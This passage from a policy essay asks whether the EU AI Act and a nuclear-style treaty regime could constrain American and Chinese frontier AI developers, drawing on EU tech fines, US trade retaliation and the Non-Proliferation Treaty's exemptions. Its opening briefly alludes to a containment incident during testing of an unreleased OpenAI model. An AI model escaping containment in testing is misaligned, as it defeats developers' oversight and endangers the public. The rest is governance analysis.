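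The Commission could also argue that the companies had failed to manage risk properly. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) points out that once the Act covers a powerful model, its developer must assess and reduce serious risks throughout the model's life, including before release. Poor containment in a test could then breach that duty. This argument looks easier to make about models the company also sells in Europe. Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* says that the models in OpenAI's incident were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 publicly the same month, but it could still claim the exemption for the other model.

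Pistillo, who works at the AI safety lab Apollo Research, was mainly asking whether the Act covers models that companies use only internally, a question he considers open. On his preferred reading, the Act applies once a company starts using an AI system internally, unless it built and uses the system solely for scientific research. On that reading, earlier testing is probably exempt, so it would help the Commission with ordinary internal use but might not help with the summer's tests. One of his main arguments also depends on the company using the system in the EU, so a model that served only staff in San Francisco might not be covered unless the company also used its output in Europe.

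An international licence would need to cover this stage of development above all, because a dangerous model could do harm before anyone sold it. If the courts read the exemption broadly, Europe could punish an American developer for the products it sold but not for much of its development work.

### Earlier fines on American companies

The Commission has a much longer record with older technologies. In 2025 it fined four large American companies under three different laws.

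| Company and date | Fine | Appeal | Change in conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, April 2025 | €500 million | Appealed in July 2025 | Loosened its App Store rules and changed its fees |
| Meta, April 2025 | €200 million | Appealed in July 2025 | Agreed to offer ads that use less personal data |
| Google, September 2025 | €2.95 billion | Said it would appeal | Proposed changes to its advertising tools, but no sale |
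| X, December 2025 | €120 million | Appealed in February 2026 | Had to propose fixes; the outcome is unclear |

It is also unclear whether any of the four has paid. A company that appeals can usually give the Commission a bank guarantee instead of paying the fine, and appeals take years. The Court of Justice upheld a €2.42 billion fine on Google in 2024, seven years after the Commission imposed it.

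Apple and Meta were the first companies fined under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms. Apple had kept app developers from steering customers to offers outside its App Store, and Meta had not given users a version of its service that used less of their data (Munch, 2025, *European Commission fines Apple and Meta for not complying with the DMA*). The European Commission also fined Google under ordinary competition law for favouring its own advertising exchange. It fined X under the Digital Services Act, partly because anyone could buy a blue check mark that seemed to show X had verified their identity.

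The orders to change conduct probably mattered more to Apple and Meta than the fines did. Apple's fine was about 0.15 per cent of its annual revenue, against a legal maximum of 10 per cent. Meta's was similarly small, but the company complained that changing its business model would amount to a "multi-billion-dollar tariff", according to PetaPixel's *EU Fines Apple and Meta Combined $800 Million for DMA Violations* (2025). Both companies had 60 days to comply or face further penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover for each day of delay. Apple announced new terms as the deadline arrived. AlgeriaTech's *The First DMA Fines Land on Apple and Meta* reports that Apple replaced a fixed charge per installation with percentage commissions, and that it had to comply while its appeal continued. Meta had already revised its advertising model in November 2024, and it promised a further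 change from January 2026.

Article 101 of the AI Act mentions periodic penalty payments but sets no rate for them. Without daily penalties, a developer could find it cheaper to pay one fine and keep selling its model while it fought the case in court.

European courts have not readily sided with the companies. In July 2026 the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, upheld the Commission's decision that the Digital Markets Act applied to Apple's App Store and its iPhone operating system, as Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026) reports. That case did not concern the €500 million fine. The ruling came almost three years after the decision, long enough for a frontier developer to train several generations of models.

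### How Washington responded

In February 2025 President Trump ordered his officials to consider tariffs against countries that fined or taxed American technology companies unfairly. Two months later the European Commission fined Apple and Meta while negotiating with him to avoid tariffs on European goods (Fortune, 2025). The White House called the fines "economic extortion".

Trump's threats grew more specific in August 2025, when he said he would put new tariffs on countries with digital rules that harmed American companies and restrict their access to American chips. When the Commission fined Google on 5 September, he threatened an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act, which allows the president to retaliate against unfair foreign practices. In November, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told European ministers they could get lower steel and aluminium tariffs if they reconsidered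 their digital rules.

The X fine brought the strongest reaction. Within two weeks, the US trade representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies and named possible targets, including SAP, Spotify and Mistral, France's leading AI developer. On 23 December the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States. One was Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, and the others worked for groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation. In March 2026 the trade representative opened a Section 301 investigation of the EU and 15 other economies, but it concerned excess industrial capacity, not digital rules.

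There is some evidence that this pressure delayed European decisions. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the Commission had held up its case against X until trade talks with Washington were further along. The Commission had sent X preliminary findings a year earlier, and it announced a fine five months after the report. It left questions about illegal content and disinformation for later. The Commission had also planned to fine Google on 1 September but did so on 5 September. According to press reports, the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, had objected to the earlier date because the EU was still waiting for the United States to cut its tariffs on European cars.

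It is harder to tell whether the pressure made the penalties smaller. The fines on Apple and Meta were low, but they were the first under a new law and covered short periods. The Google fine was one of the largest the Commission has ever imposed, but the Commission did not make Google sell part of its advertising business, though it had suggested in 2023 that only a sale would solve the problem. The EU has also amended the AI Act to postpone many of its rules on high-risk uses of AI, but European companies had lobbied for that too, and the EU kept the fines for general-purpose models.

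American threats seem to have affected when the Commission made its decisions more than whether it made them. But these cases were about app stores, advertising and check marks. Washington would probably react more strongly if the Commission took a leading AI model off the market. Europe also depends on American chips and models, as the Fable export order showed when it cut off European users in June.

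### Losing Europe and keeping the model

Even a complete European ban would leave a developer free to train models and sell them elsewhere. A 2023 Italian order had a similar limit on a smaller scale. Italy's data protection authority told OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI switched ChatGPT off in Italy, restoring it four weeks later after adding privacy information and an age check. The order forced OpenAI to change its product but did not prevent it from working on its next models. In December 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT's handling of personal data, but a court later annulled the fine.

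A company can also choose to leave. Apple has held back its new Siri AI from the EU and blames European rules. Virkkunen replied that nothing in the Digital Markets Act prevented the launch and that it was Apple's "own decision", according to Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026). A frontier developer could make the same choice if the Commission demanded too much. Suppose it earns 100 units a year, 15 of them in Europe. The largest fine would be 3 units, so it would lose less by paying the fine than by leaving. But if satisfying the Commission meant delaying its next model everywhere, at a cost of 20 units, it would lose less by giving up the European market.

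The most Europe can demand of an American AI company is roughly what the European market is worth to that company. If the company left, the European Commission would lose most of its influence over the company's future models. It could still fine the company for past conduct, but American courts generally refuse to collect penalties for foreign governments.

The EU acts under its own law and not under a treaty that the United States joined, so Washington can portray a fine as a foreign attack on an American company. In other ways the EU has an easier task than an international AI regime would, because the Commission can act for 27 countries at once and neither superpower can block its decisions. If the Commission dropped a strong case against OpenAI or Anthropic because of American threats, a looser group of countries would be unlikely to do better. A fine would be weaker evidence that such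 a group could succeed, because either company could pay it out of a few days' revenue. The Commission would face a harder test if it ordered one of them to withdraw a leading model and had to maintain the order while Washington threatened tariffs.

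## How the nuclear order exempts the nuclear-weapon states

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Belfield and others use as a model for AI, exempts five states, whereas the European Union's AI Act gives American developers no exemption. The treaty opened for signature in 1968 and has about 190 members, so it offers decades of evidence on how a regime works when its strongest members are exempt from some of its rules. Part of the exemption is written into the treaty. The rest comes from the five states' duty to disarm, which nobody can enforce, and from their vetoes in the UN Security Council.

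### Compulsory and voluntary inspections

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China qualified, and a country that exploded its first device later cannot. Article I forbids the five from giving nuclear weapons to anyone or helping other states get them. Under Article II, every other member promises not to make or acquire any. Article III requires these members to accept safeguards, which are inspections and accounting checks by the IAEA to make sure that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. No article gives the five a right to their weapons, but they can keep them because the ban on making or acquiring them applies only to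 the other members.

The IAEA's *Safeguards agreements* reports that 182 states had comprehensive agreements in May 2023. These agreements cover all the nuclear material in each country. The five nuclear-weapon states have "voluntary offer" agreements instead. Each government offers some facilities, and the agency chooses which of them to inspect. According to *Voluntary Offer Agreement*, from the British nuclear regulator ONR, the five volunteered to ease fears that inspections would put other countries' nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage.

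Few facilities come under these agreements. In 2022 there was one storage site in the United States, another in Russia, two plants in China, and three facilities each in France and the United Kingdom, according to Hiroshima for Peace, a disarmament website. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission says the IAEA has inspected twelve of its licensed facilities since 1980. For 2024, the IAEA's conclusion about the five nuclear-weapon states covered only material in "selected facilities".

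An AI regime could easily end up with the same arrangement. Companies in Japan or France might agree to show inspectors their models only if American companies did too, and Washington might then offer a few commercial data centres for inspection while keeping its military ones closed. The offer would ease complaints about unfair competition, but inspectors would learn little about the most advanced models.

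The other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty cannot remove the exemption by outvoting the five nuclear-weapon states. Under Article VIII, an amendment needs a majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state and every party on the IAEA's board. The other members had leverage once, in 1995, when the treaty's initial 25-year term ended and a majority had to decide how long to extend it. They extended it indefinitely, in return for new promises on disarmament.

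*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, helps to explain why the superpowers agreed to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to cement American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. On this account, the superpowers supported the treaty because it restricted other countries, and they might never have joined one that took away their own weapons.

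### A duty to disarm without a court to enforce it

Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty commits every party, including the five nuclear-weapon states, to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice unanimously held that states must also bring those negotiations to a conclusion. But the treaty sets no deadline, gives inspectors no role in checking progress, and names no body that could punish delay. The five are therefore exempt from this obligation in practice, in addition to being legally exempt from the treaty's ban on acquiring nuclear weapons.

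In April 2014 the Marshall Islands filed cases at the International Court of Justice against all nine nuclear-armed states, seeking to enforce the duty to negotiate nuclear disarmament. The United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons in the islands between 1946 and 1958. Only the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's general jurisdiction. The other six would have had to consent to the cases, and none did.

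The court dismissed the remaining three cases in October 2016. It held that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them, because the three governments could not have known that it was accusing them of a breach. The judges split 9 to 7 in the Indian and Pakistani cases and 8 to 8 in the British one, which the president decided with his casting vote. The court did not consider whether the United Kingdom had complied with its disarmament obligations. Four months later, the United Kingdom changed its acceptance of the court's jurisdiction to exclude cases about nuclear disarmament unless the other four nuclear-weapon states also take part.

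The Marshall Islands also sued the United States in an American court. In 2017 a federal appeals court held that judges could not enforce Article VI, for much the same reason the Supreme Court gave in *Medellín*.

The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 now, mostly because Washington and Moscow cut their arsenals, together or separately, when it suited them. The other NPT members could not hold them to any particular number. New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads until it expired on 5 February 2026, and Article VI gave the other members no means of keeping that limit in place.

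### Who votes on the penalty

When IAEA inspectors suspect a breach, their findings go to the agency's 35-member Board of Governors. If the Board finds non-compliance, the agency's Statute requires the Board to tell the Security Council and the General Assembly (VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna, 2022). The agency's own penalties are light. It can cut off technical help, ask for the return of material it supplied, or suspend a member's privileges. When the Board cut most of North Korea's technical help in June 1994, North Korea left the agency within days.

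Heavier penalties have to come from the Security Council, whose permanent members are the five recognized nuclear-weapon states. Sanctions need nine votes out of fifteen and no veto. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on settling it peacefully, but not from votes on sanctions. A permanent member can therefore veto sanctions against itself or a friendly state.

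No state has a veto on the IAEA's Board of Governors, so the Board can find a state in noncompliance over the objections of great powers, even if they can then block penalties in the UN Security Council. An AI regime that had independent inspectors but left penalties to a council of major powers would likewise find violations that those powers could prevent it from punishing.

The Board has never found one of the five in breach, and their voluntary agreements contain few obligations they could breach. They could still break the treaty by giving other countries prohibited nuclear help. The closest thing to a test case involved a Chinese state-owned company, which in 1995 sold about 5,000 ring magnets, which are parts for uranium centrifuges, to a Pakistani laboratory that was closed to inspectors. China had joined the treaty in 1992, and Article III forbids members to supply specialized nuclear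 equipment without safeguards, though it is debatable whether the magnets counted. The case never reached the Security Council. The United States considered sanctions under its own law but dropped the idea in May 1996 after China promised not to help such facilities again, and the company escaped serious punishment.

### How the Council treated other states

VCDNP counted six cases of non-compliance up to June 2022. The table lists them with two breaches that the Board discussed without making a finding.

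| State | Breach | Board's response | UN penalty for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Secret weapons programme | Finding, 1991 | Forced dismantling after defeat in war, with sanctions already in place |
| Romania | Small plutonium experiment under the fallen dictatorship | Finding, 1992 | None |
| North Korea | Blocked inspections, then left the treaty | Findings, 1993 and 2003 | None until its missile and nuclear tests in 2006 |
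| Libya | Secret weapons programme | Finding, 2004 | None, since it had already given the programme up |
| South Korea | Small enrichment and plutonium experiments | Concern but no finding, 2004 | None |
| Egypt | Undeclared uranium and experiments | No finding, 2005 | None |
| Iran | Hid enrichment work for 18 years | Finding, 2005 | Sanctions from 2006 |
| Syria | Built a secret reactor, which Israel bombed in 2007 | Finding, 2011 | None |

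Critics who allege favouritism usually cite South Korea. In 2000 its scientists enriched uranium to as much as 77 per cent, close to weapons grade, without telling the IAEA. They had also separated some plutonium in 1982. South Korea is an American ally, and it lobbied hard against being referred to the Security Council. Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the agency's safeguards department at the time, later criticized the IAEA Board for making a political decision when it did not refer the case.

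The South Korean breach was also tiny. The enriched uranium weighed about a fifth of a gram, and a bomb takes roughly 25 kilograms. South Korea disclosed the work itself and cooperated with the inspectors. Egypt, which received large amounts of American aid, had likewise done small-scale research, and the inspectors found no weapons programme. Iran, by contrast, had built or planned whole enrichment plants and changed its story as inspectors learned more.

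Romania is a better comparison for South Korea than Iran is. Its breach was about as small, and its government also volunteered the information, yet the Board made a formal finding of noncompliance and reported it to the Security Council. Romania's new leaders had no reason to resist a finding against the dictator they had replaced, whereas South Korea's leaders would have had to accept one against their own scientists. Political ties may therefore have spared South Korea a formal finding, but it would probably have escaped sanctions without them, since Romania wasn't penalized either.

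Libya had a far more serious programme and few supporters on the UN Security Council. It avoided a penalty by giving up the programme and letting American, British and IAEA experts remove the equipment. The IAEA Board reported the case to the Security Council mainly for information.

Protection by a permanent member mattered most when the protected state refused to cooperate. Syria gave inspectors little help, but Russia and China had voted against the Board's finding and the Council did nothing. China also kept North Korea's case from leading to sanctions for more than a decade, but voted for sanctions within a week of North Korea's nuclear test in October 2006. Russia voted for them too, but in March 2024, when it was using North Korean weapons in Ukraine, it vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that monitored the sanctions.

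Eight cases are too few to separate the effect of alliances from the effect of the breach itself, especially because the friendliest states had also committed the smallest breaches. The Security Council has been reluctant to punish states that cooperate, and permanent members have often shielded partners that did not cooperate. North Korea's nuclear test was alarming enough to overcome that protection, but by then the country already had a bomb. A regime that waited for equally clear proof that an AI model was dangerous would act too late to stop anyone from building it.

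*Exposing nuclear non-compliance* proposes that the Security Council decide on some consequences in advance. It would adopt general resolutions requiring any state the IAEA found in non-compliance to suspend sensitive work, such as uranium enrichment, until it returned to compliance. A permanent member would find it harder to protect an ally, because its veto could no longer block the first measures. The five permanent members would have to approve the resolutions beforehand, but they would give up little, since the IAEA does not inspect their weapons programmes.

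### The trade waiver for India

India never joined the treaty, so building nuclear weapons did not violate it. Its first test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The United States, Canada and other exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates limits on nuclear trade. In 1992 the group's members agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to countries that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear material, but exempted the five nuclear-weapon states. India refused the safeguards, so its nuclear power industry had to manage largely without foreign supplies.

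India conducted nuclear tests again in May 1998, which automatically triggered sanctions under American law. President Clinton eased them within months, and President Bush lifted the rest in September 2001, when Washington wanted help from India and Pakistan after the terrorist attacks. In 2005 Bush offered India civilian nuclear trade. His administration saw India as a partner against China and a large market for American business.

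The Nuclear Suppliers Group decides by consensus, and Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the members that resisted a waiver for India. After heavy American lobbying, the group's 45 members approved the waiver on 6 September 2008. India did not have to give up any nuclear weapons. It put 14 of its 22 reactors under safeguards, kept the others for military or undeclared purposes, and repeated its voluntary pledge not to conduct nuclear tests.

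Pakistan asked for the same terms but did not get them. China then agreed to supply Pakistan with two more reactors, saying that an older contract allowed it, though American officials disagreed.

The treaty's cutoff date still prevents India from becoming a sixth nuclear-weapon state. The suppliers' rules were easier to change, and they mattered more to India. An AI regime that relied on withholding chips could face similar pressure. A large country might stay outside, build its own frontier models and wait until a superpower wanted it as a partner badly enough to restore its chip supply. Other countries would then have less reason to accept the full rules.

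### Iran and the treaty since 2025

The Board found Iran in non-compliance again on 12 June 2025 because Iran had not cooperated with an inquiry into uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined the attack before a ceasefire ended the fighting after 12 days. Both states have nuclear weapons and acted without the Security Council's permission.

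UN sanctions on Iran returned that September through an unusual procedure called snapback. A 2015 deal had limited Iran's nuclear work in return for sanctions relief. Under the Council resolution that endorsed the deal, if a party complained that Iran was not complying, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote. France, Germany and the United Kingdom complained in August 2025, and Russia and China could not stop the process.

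An AI regime could copy snapback, which reverses the usual effect of the veto. A revocation would take effect unless the council voted to cancel it, so a superpower could not save its developer alone. But Russia and China had accepted snapback for penalties on Iran, and had no reason to expect that anyone could use it against them. Snapback also cannot force states to apply the sanctions. In November 2025, the *U.S. Statement* (2025) to the Board treated the earlier resolutions as back in effect, but Russia and China denied that they were.

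A second war began on 28 February 2026, and attacks again hit Iranian nuclear sites (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). In June the Board called on Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors check it (The Express Tribune, 2026). Iran did not comply, and on 9 September the Board reported it to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The vote was 23 to 3, with eight abstentions (ABC News, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*, 2026). Russia, China and Niger voted against.

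Russia and China could block new sanctions on Iran, although they could not stop the IAEA from reporting it to the Security Council. The two countries and Iran declared that the referral "lacks a legal basis", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The Council discussed the case on 27 October, but Al-Monitor describes the referral as largely symbolic because Russia and China have vetoes.

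The bombing did more damage to Iran's programme than sanctions had. Murphy (2026) writes in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. But Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites since. The IAEA's last estimate put Iran's stock at 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for up to ten bombs if enriched further, and nobody outside Iran can say where all of it is. In November Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed under military threat, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

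The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues would let members attack data centres as a last resort. After an attack, inspectors might lose access to the AI programme, as they did to Iran's nuclear programme, and a developer could copy a finished model and move it far more easily than anyone can move uranium. The states that attacked Iran failed to secure the material that worried them most, even though Iran was much less able to retaliate than the United States or China would be.

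The war also divided the treaty's members at their 2026 review conference, which ended on 22 May without an agreed text. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) cites diplomats who said the United States insisted on a sentence barring Iran from ever seeking nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities. The conference president called a third failure in a row "disastrous for this regime". The United States had blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on the Middle East, and Russia blocked it in 2022 over a Ukrainian nuclear plant that its troops occupied.

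The failed conference did not change any member's legal duties, and the treaty remains in force. Members can leave on three months' notice, but only North Korea has announced its departure.

### Whether the treaty held other countries back

President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. South Africa dismantled the six it had built and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory.

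It is harder to say how much of this the treaty caused. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three built bombs. Of the roughly 190 states that did join, only North Korea has since tested its first bomb, after announcing that it was leaving. That contrast may mostly reflect who chose to join, since governments that wanted a bomb had good reason to stay out. Downs and colleagues make the same objection to evidence of good compliance with treaties in general.

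In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016) used states' decisions about many other treaties to estimate how willing each government was to take on such commitments. They then compared members and non-members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that were similarly willing. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, so the treaty seems to have had some effect of its own. But a government's willingness to sign treaties is only a rough guide to how much it wants a bomb, and so few countries have pursued one that a handful of cases can affect the estimate.

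Miller (2014) studied the threat of sanctions in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, using data on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, a list of American sanctions over nuclear programmes, and histories of South Korea and Taiwan. In the late 1970s the US Congress made the threat more credible by passing laws that cut off aid to countries acquiring sensitive nuclear technology. Miller found that countries relying heavily on American trade and protection have since been less likely to start a weapons programme. Sanctions have seldom stopped a programme already under way, because the governments that start one despite the threat, such as North Korea's, have little American trade or protection to lose.

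South Korea and Taiwan had begun their nuclear programmes before the threat of sanctions was clear. Under American pressure, South Korea cancelled its purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium in 1976, and Taiwan gave up similar work soon afterwards. The United States could threaten the alliance that each relied on for survival. American protection may also have reduced their desire for a bomb, so it is hard to tell how much the fear of sanctions contributed to their decisions.

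The United States did not always use this power. It waived its sanctions on Pakistan in 1981 because it needed Pakistani help against Soviet troops in Afghanistan, and Pakistan continued its weapons programme. Miller's mechanism also works only for the state on which others depend, so South Korea had no similar way to make the United States give up weapons.

For more than fifty years the nuclear order has helped to restrain many states, but it exempts the strongest and has never forced any of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states to give up its weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's effect on South Korea and Taiwan was still worthwhile, because each additional nuclear-armed state would have added to the danger. A similar AI regime could slow the spread of frontier development to other countries, but it would leave the companies already at the frontier free to continue.

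## What a similar exemption would do to an AI regime's legitimacy

If an AI regime exempted American and Chinese developers, every other country would have to obey limits that the United States and China could ignore. The other countries would accept this more readily if they thought the regime was legitimate. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two senses of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, which includes making rules and penalizing those who break them. It is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it has this right. An unequal AI regime could be legitimate in one sense but not the other.

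### The case for tolerating inequality

The international relations theorist Hedley Bull gave the classic defence of special rights for great powers in *The Anarchical Society* (1977). He argued that great powers keep order partly because they are so much stronger than other states. They can settle crises among themselves and use their power to contain conflicts between smaller states. On this reasoning, Washington and Beijing could agree on a limit for AI more quickly than 190 governments could, and they have the means to stop others from crossing it.

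Bull thought smaller states would accept the great powers' special role only if those powers avoided flagrantly disorderly conduct, met some of the demands for a fairer world, and gave important secondary powers a share in decisions. He also thought that great powers could not openly spell out the full extent of their privileges, because other states believe in sovereign equality. By 1980 he doubted that the United States and the Soviet Union were meeting their responsibilities, and he titled an essay on them "The Great Irresponsibles?"

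In *Great powers and outlaw states*, the legal scholar Gerry Simpson (2004) describes how an order officially based on sovereign equality has accommodated the great powers since the early nineteenth century. In what he calls "legalized hegemony", smaller powers recognize an elite's superior status as a political fact, and the elite acquires "constitutional privileges, rights and duties" while treating its own members as rough equals. The UN Security Council fits this definition well, since its five permanent members have vetoes and share responsibility for international peace. A bare exemption for American and Chinese developers would not fit, because it would give the two governments a privilege without any duties.

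Simpson describes this arrangement more than he recommends it. In *Great Powers and Outlaw States Redux* (2013), he considers when to constrain hegemony because it threatens the rule of law, and when to promote it for a more important end. Preventing an AI catastrophe could be such an end, but a superpower could also use that argument to excuse almost anything its developers did.

The most practical argument is that an unequal regime may be better than none. Buchanan and Keohane point out that weak states form the majority in most international institutions and generally have more to fear from powerful states acting outside those institutions. They also think that withholding support until an institution is fully just is self-defeating, because progress towards justice needs working institutions. Brazil or Indonesia would gain little from rejecting an unequal AI treaty if the superpowers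 then did as they liked without inspections. Each would also gain from the treaty's limits on its neighbours, even if the treaty did not bind Washington.

### The charge of nuclear apartheid

Critics of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have long called it "nuclear apartheid". Indian politicians made the phrase famous, but people who worked to save the treaty have also made the charge. Jayantha Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan diplomat who presided over the 1995 conference that extended the treaty indefinitely, later saw little hope for non-proliferation in "a world structured by the rules of nuclear apartheid".

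In *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, the political scientist Nina Tannenwald (2013) accepts that rules can place unequal demands on states if there is a principled reason. She finds that reason in the original bargain of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which the inequality would end when the five nuclear-weapon states disarmed. That end "may be distant, but it cannot be nonexistent". Most other members now believe that the five intend to keep their weapons. In her terms, a regime for transforming the nuclear order has become one for managing the status quo.

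Tannenwald also notes that the chemical and biological weapons treaties impose the same bans on every member. The United States, Russia and China have all joined them, so great powers do sometimes accept equal rules. But they valued those weapons much less than nuclear ones, and both superpowers value frontier AI very highly.

Many countries have responded to the nuclear inequality with the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for all members equally. It was adopted in 2017 and has been in force since 2021. The treaty has 75 full members and 26 more signatories, together a majority of the world's countries, according to allAfrica's *Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer* (2026), a UN News report. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) reports that NATO members, Japan,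 South Korea and Australia, which rely on American nuclear protection, were also absent from the treaty's first review conference.

That conference ended in New York on 4 December with a declaration against "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence", as Jiji Press reports in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). Melissa Parke, who heads the main campaign for the ban, rejected the idea behind Bull's defence of the great powers, saying there is no such thing as "the responsible management of a genocidal capability".

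The ban treaty shows that many countries object to the exemption but can do little about it. Almost all the ban's members have stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they evidently prefer an unequal regime to none. Countries other than the superpowers might respond to an unequal AI regime the same way, by joining it, complaining about it, and signing a stricter treaty that no frontier developer's government would accept.

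### Testing two unequal AI regimes

Buchanan and Keohane propose three tests of normative legitimacy. An institution should meet a minimal moral standard, provide benefits that feasible alternatives would not, and have integrity, meaning that its conduct roughly matches its stated procedures and goals. They treat these as "counting principles", so an institution's claim to legitimacy is stronger the more tests it meets and the more fully it meets them.

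Two AI regimes could both leave American and Chinese developers free to exceed a training limit. A declared-exemption regime would exempt them in its text. A nominally equal regime would apply the limit to everyone on paper, but its members would never enforce it against those two countries.

The moral test is easy to pass because it rules out only institutions that persist in serious injustices, above all violations of basic human rights. Buchanan and Keohane admit that it does not answer the complaint that rich countries dominate. A regime would not fail the test just by exempting a superpower's developer. It might fail if its penalties put lives at risk in weak states over conduct it tolerated in strong ones, for example if members bombed a data centre in a small country and killed its staff but overlooked the same breach in Texas.

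Buchanan and Keohane also warn against "duty dumping", or assuming that an institution must do something just because it has the resources. People harmed by an American or Chinese model would have a stronger complaint against the nominally equal regime, which would have promised to protect them, than against the declared-exemption regime, which would never have made that promise.

A regime with a declared exemption and one with only nominal equality might look much alike on comparative benefit, because the same developers would go unpunished under both. Nominal equality has one practical advantage, because a later president, a state attorney general or a Chinese regulator could cite a rule that already covered the company. But it could also lead smaller countries to neglect their own precautions in the mistaken belief that someone was policing frontier AI.

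Both regimes would do badly on this test if an equal and enforceable regime were feasible. Nobody can be sure in advance whether such a regime is feasible, and the superpowers would have good reason to insist on an exemption as a condition of joining.

The two regimes differ most clearly in integrity. Buchanan and Keohane use Stone's findings on the IMF as an example of an institution failing on integrity, because the Fund relaxed its own standards for countries with powerful friends. The nominally equal regime would fail in the same way. The declared-exemption regime would at least follow its own procedures, but it could still fail on its goals. Its officials could honestly say it was doing its job if governments had set it up to stop dangerous AI from spreading to more countries. But if the goal was to keep anyone from losing control of a frontier model, the exemption would predictably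 defeat the regime's purpose.

So a regime with a declared exemption has the better normative claim, but it may be harder to create. Bull's point about unspoken privileges suggests that many governments would sign a treaty that sets the same rules for every state and quietly tolerate uneven enforcement, but would refuse to sign one that states their inferior status.

Buchanan and Keohane think legitimacy normally requires the continuing consent of democratic states, but that this consent is not enough, partly because a weak state often cannot realistically stay out. A country that signed an AI treaty to keep its supply of chips would have had little real choice. Buchanan and Keohane therefore want outsiders to be able to see how an institution works and challenge the terms on which it answers for its decisions. Under either regime, members could publish their reasons whenever they left a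 breach unpunished. The company would still escape punishment, but members would find it harder to deny that it had received special treatment.

### Does unfairness change what states do?

Christopher Ford, a former American arms control official, observes in the Hudson Institute's *Haves and Have Nots Unfairness in Nuclear Weapons Possession* that people argue about nuclear weapons in moral terms more often than they do about other technologies. Some critics think that complaints about fairness have little effect on conduct, and suspect that governments use them to cover other motives. On their account, a country seeks the bomb because its neighbours threaten it, and would do so however many warheads Washington gave up.

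Tannenwald replies that governments with no interest in a bomb make the same complaints. She argues that members such as Brazil and Egypt support the treaty but resist new obligations, including stronger inspections and tougher rules on withdrawal, because the burden would fall on them. In April 2013 Egypt's delegation walked out of a treaty meeting after the United States and others failed to hold a promised conference on a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. After nuclear suppliers gave India its waiver, Pakistan called it discriminatory and blocked talks on a ban on producing bomb material, though it also feared that the ban would lock in India's larger stockpile. Tannenwald concedes that security and economic interests explain some of this reluctance.

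Knopf (2012), in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, compares the arguments for and against a link between disarmament by the nuclear-weapon states and restraint by others. The link could be direct, if a country built a bomb in response to those states' arsenals, or indirect, if resentful members stopped helping to enforce the rules. In a summary of the article, *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress* (2013), he calls fairness the most potent reason to expect a link, because states that feel cheated may refuse to cooperate even when stopping others from getting the bomb is in their interest. But he expects renewed disarmament efforts to have a modest overall effect, and he warns that disarmament could worry allies who depend on American protection.

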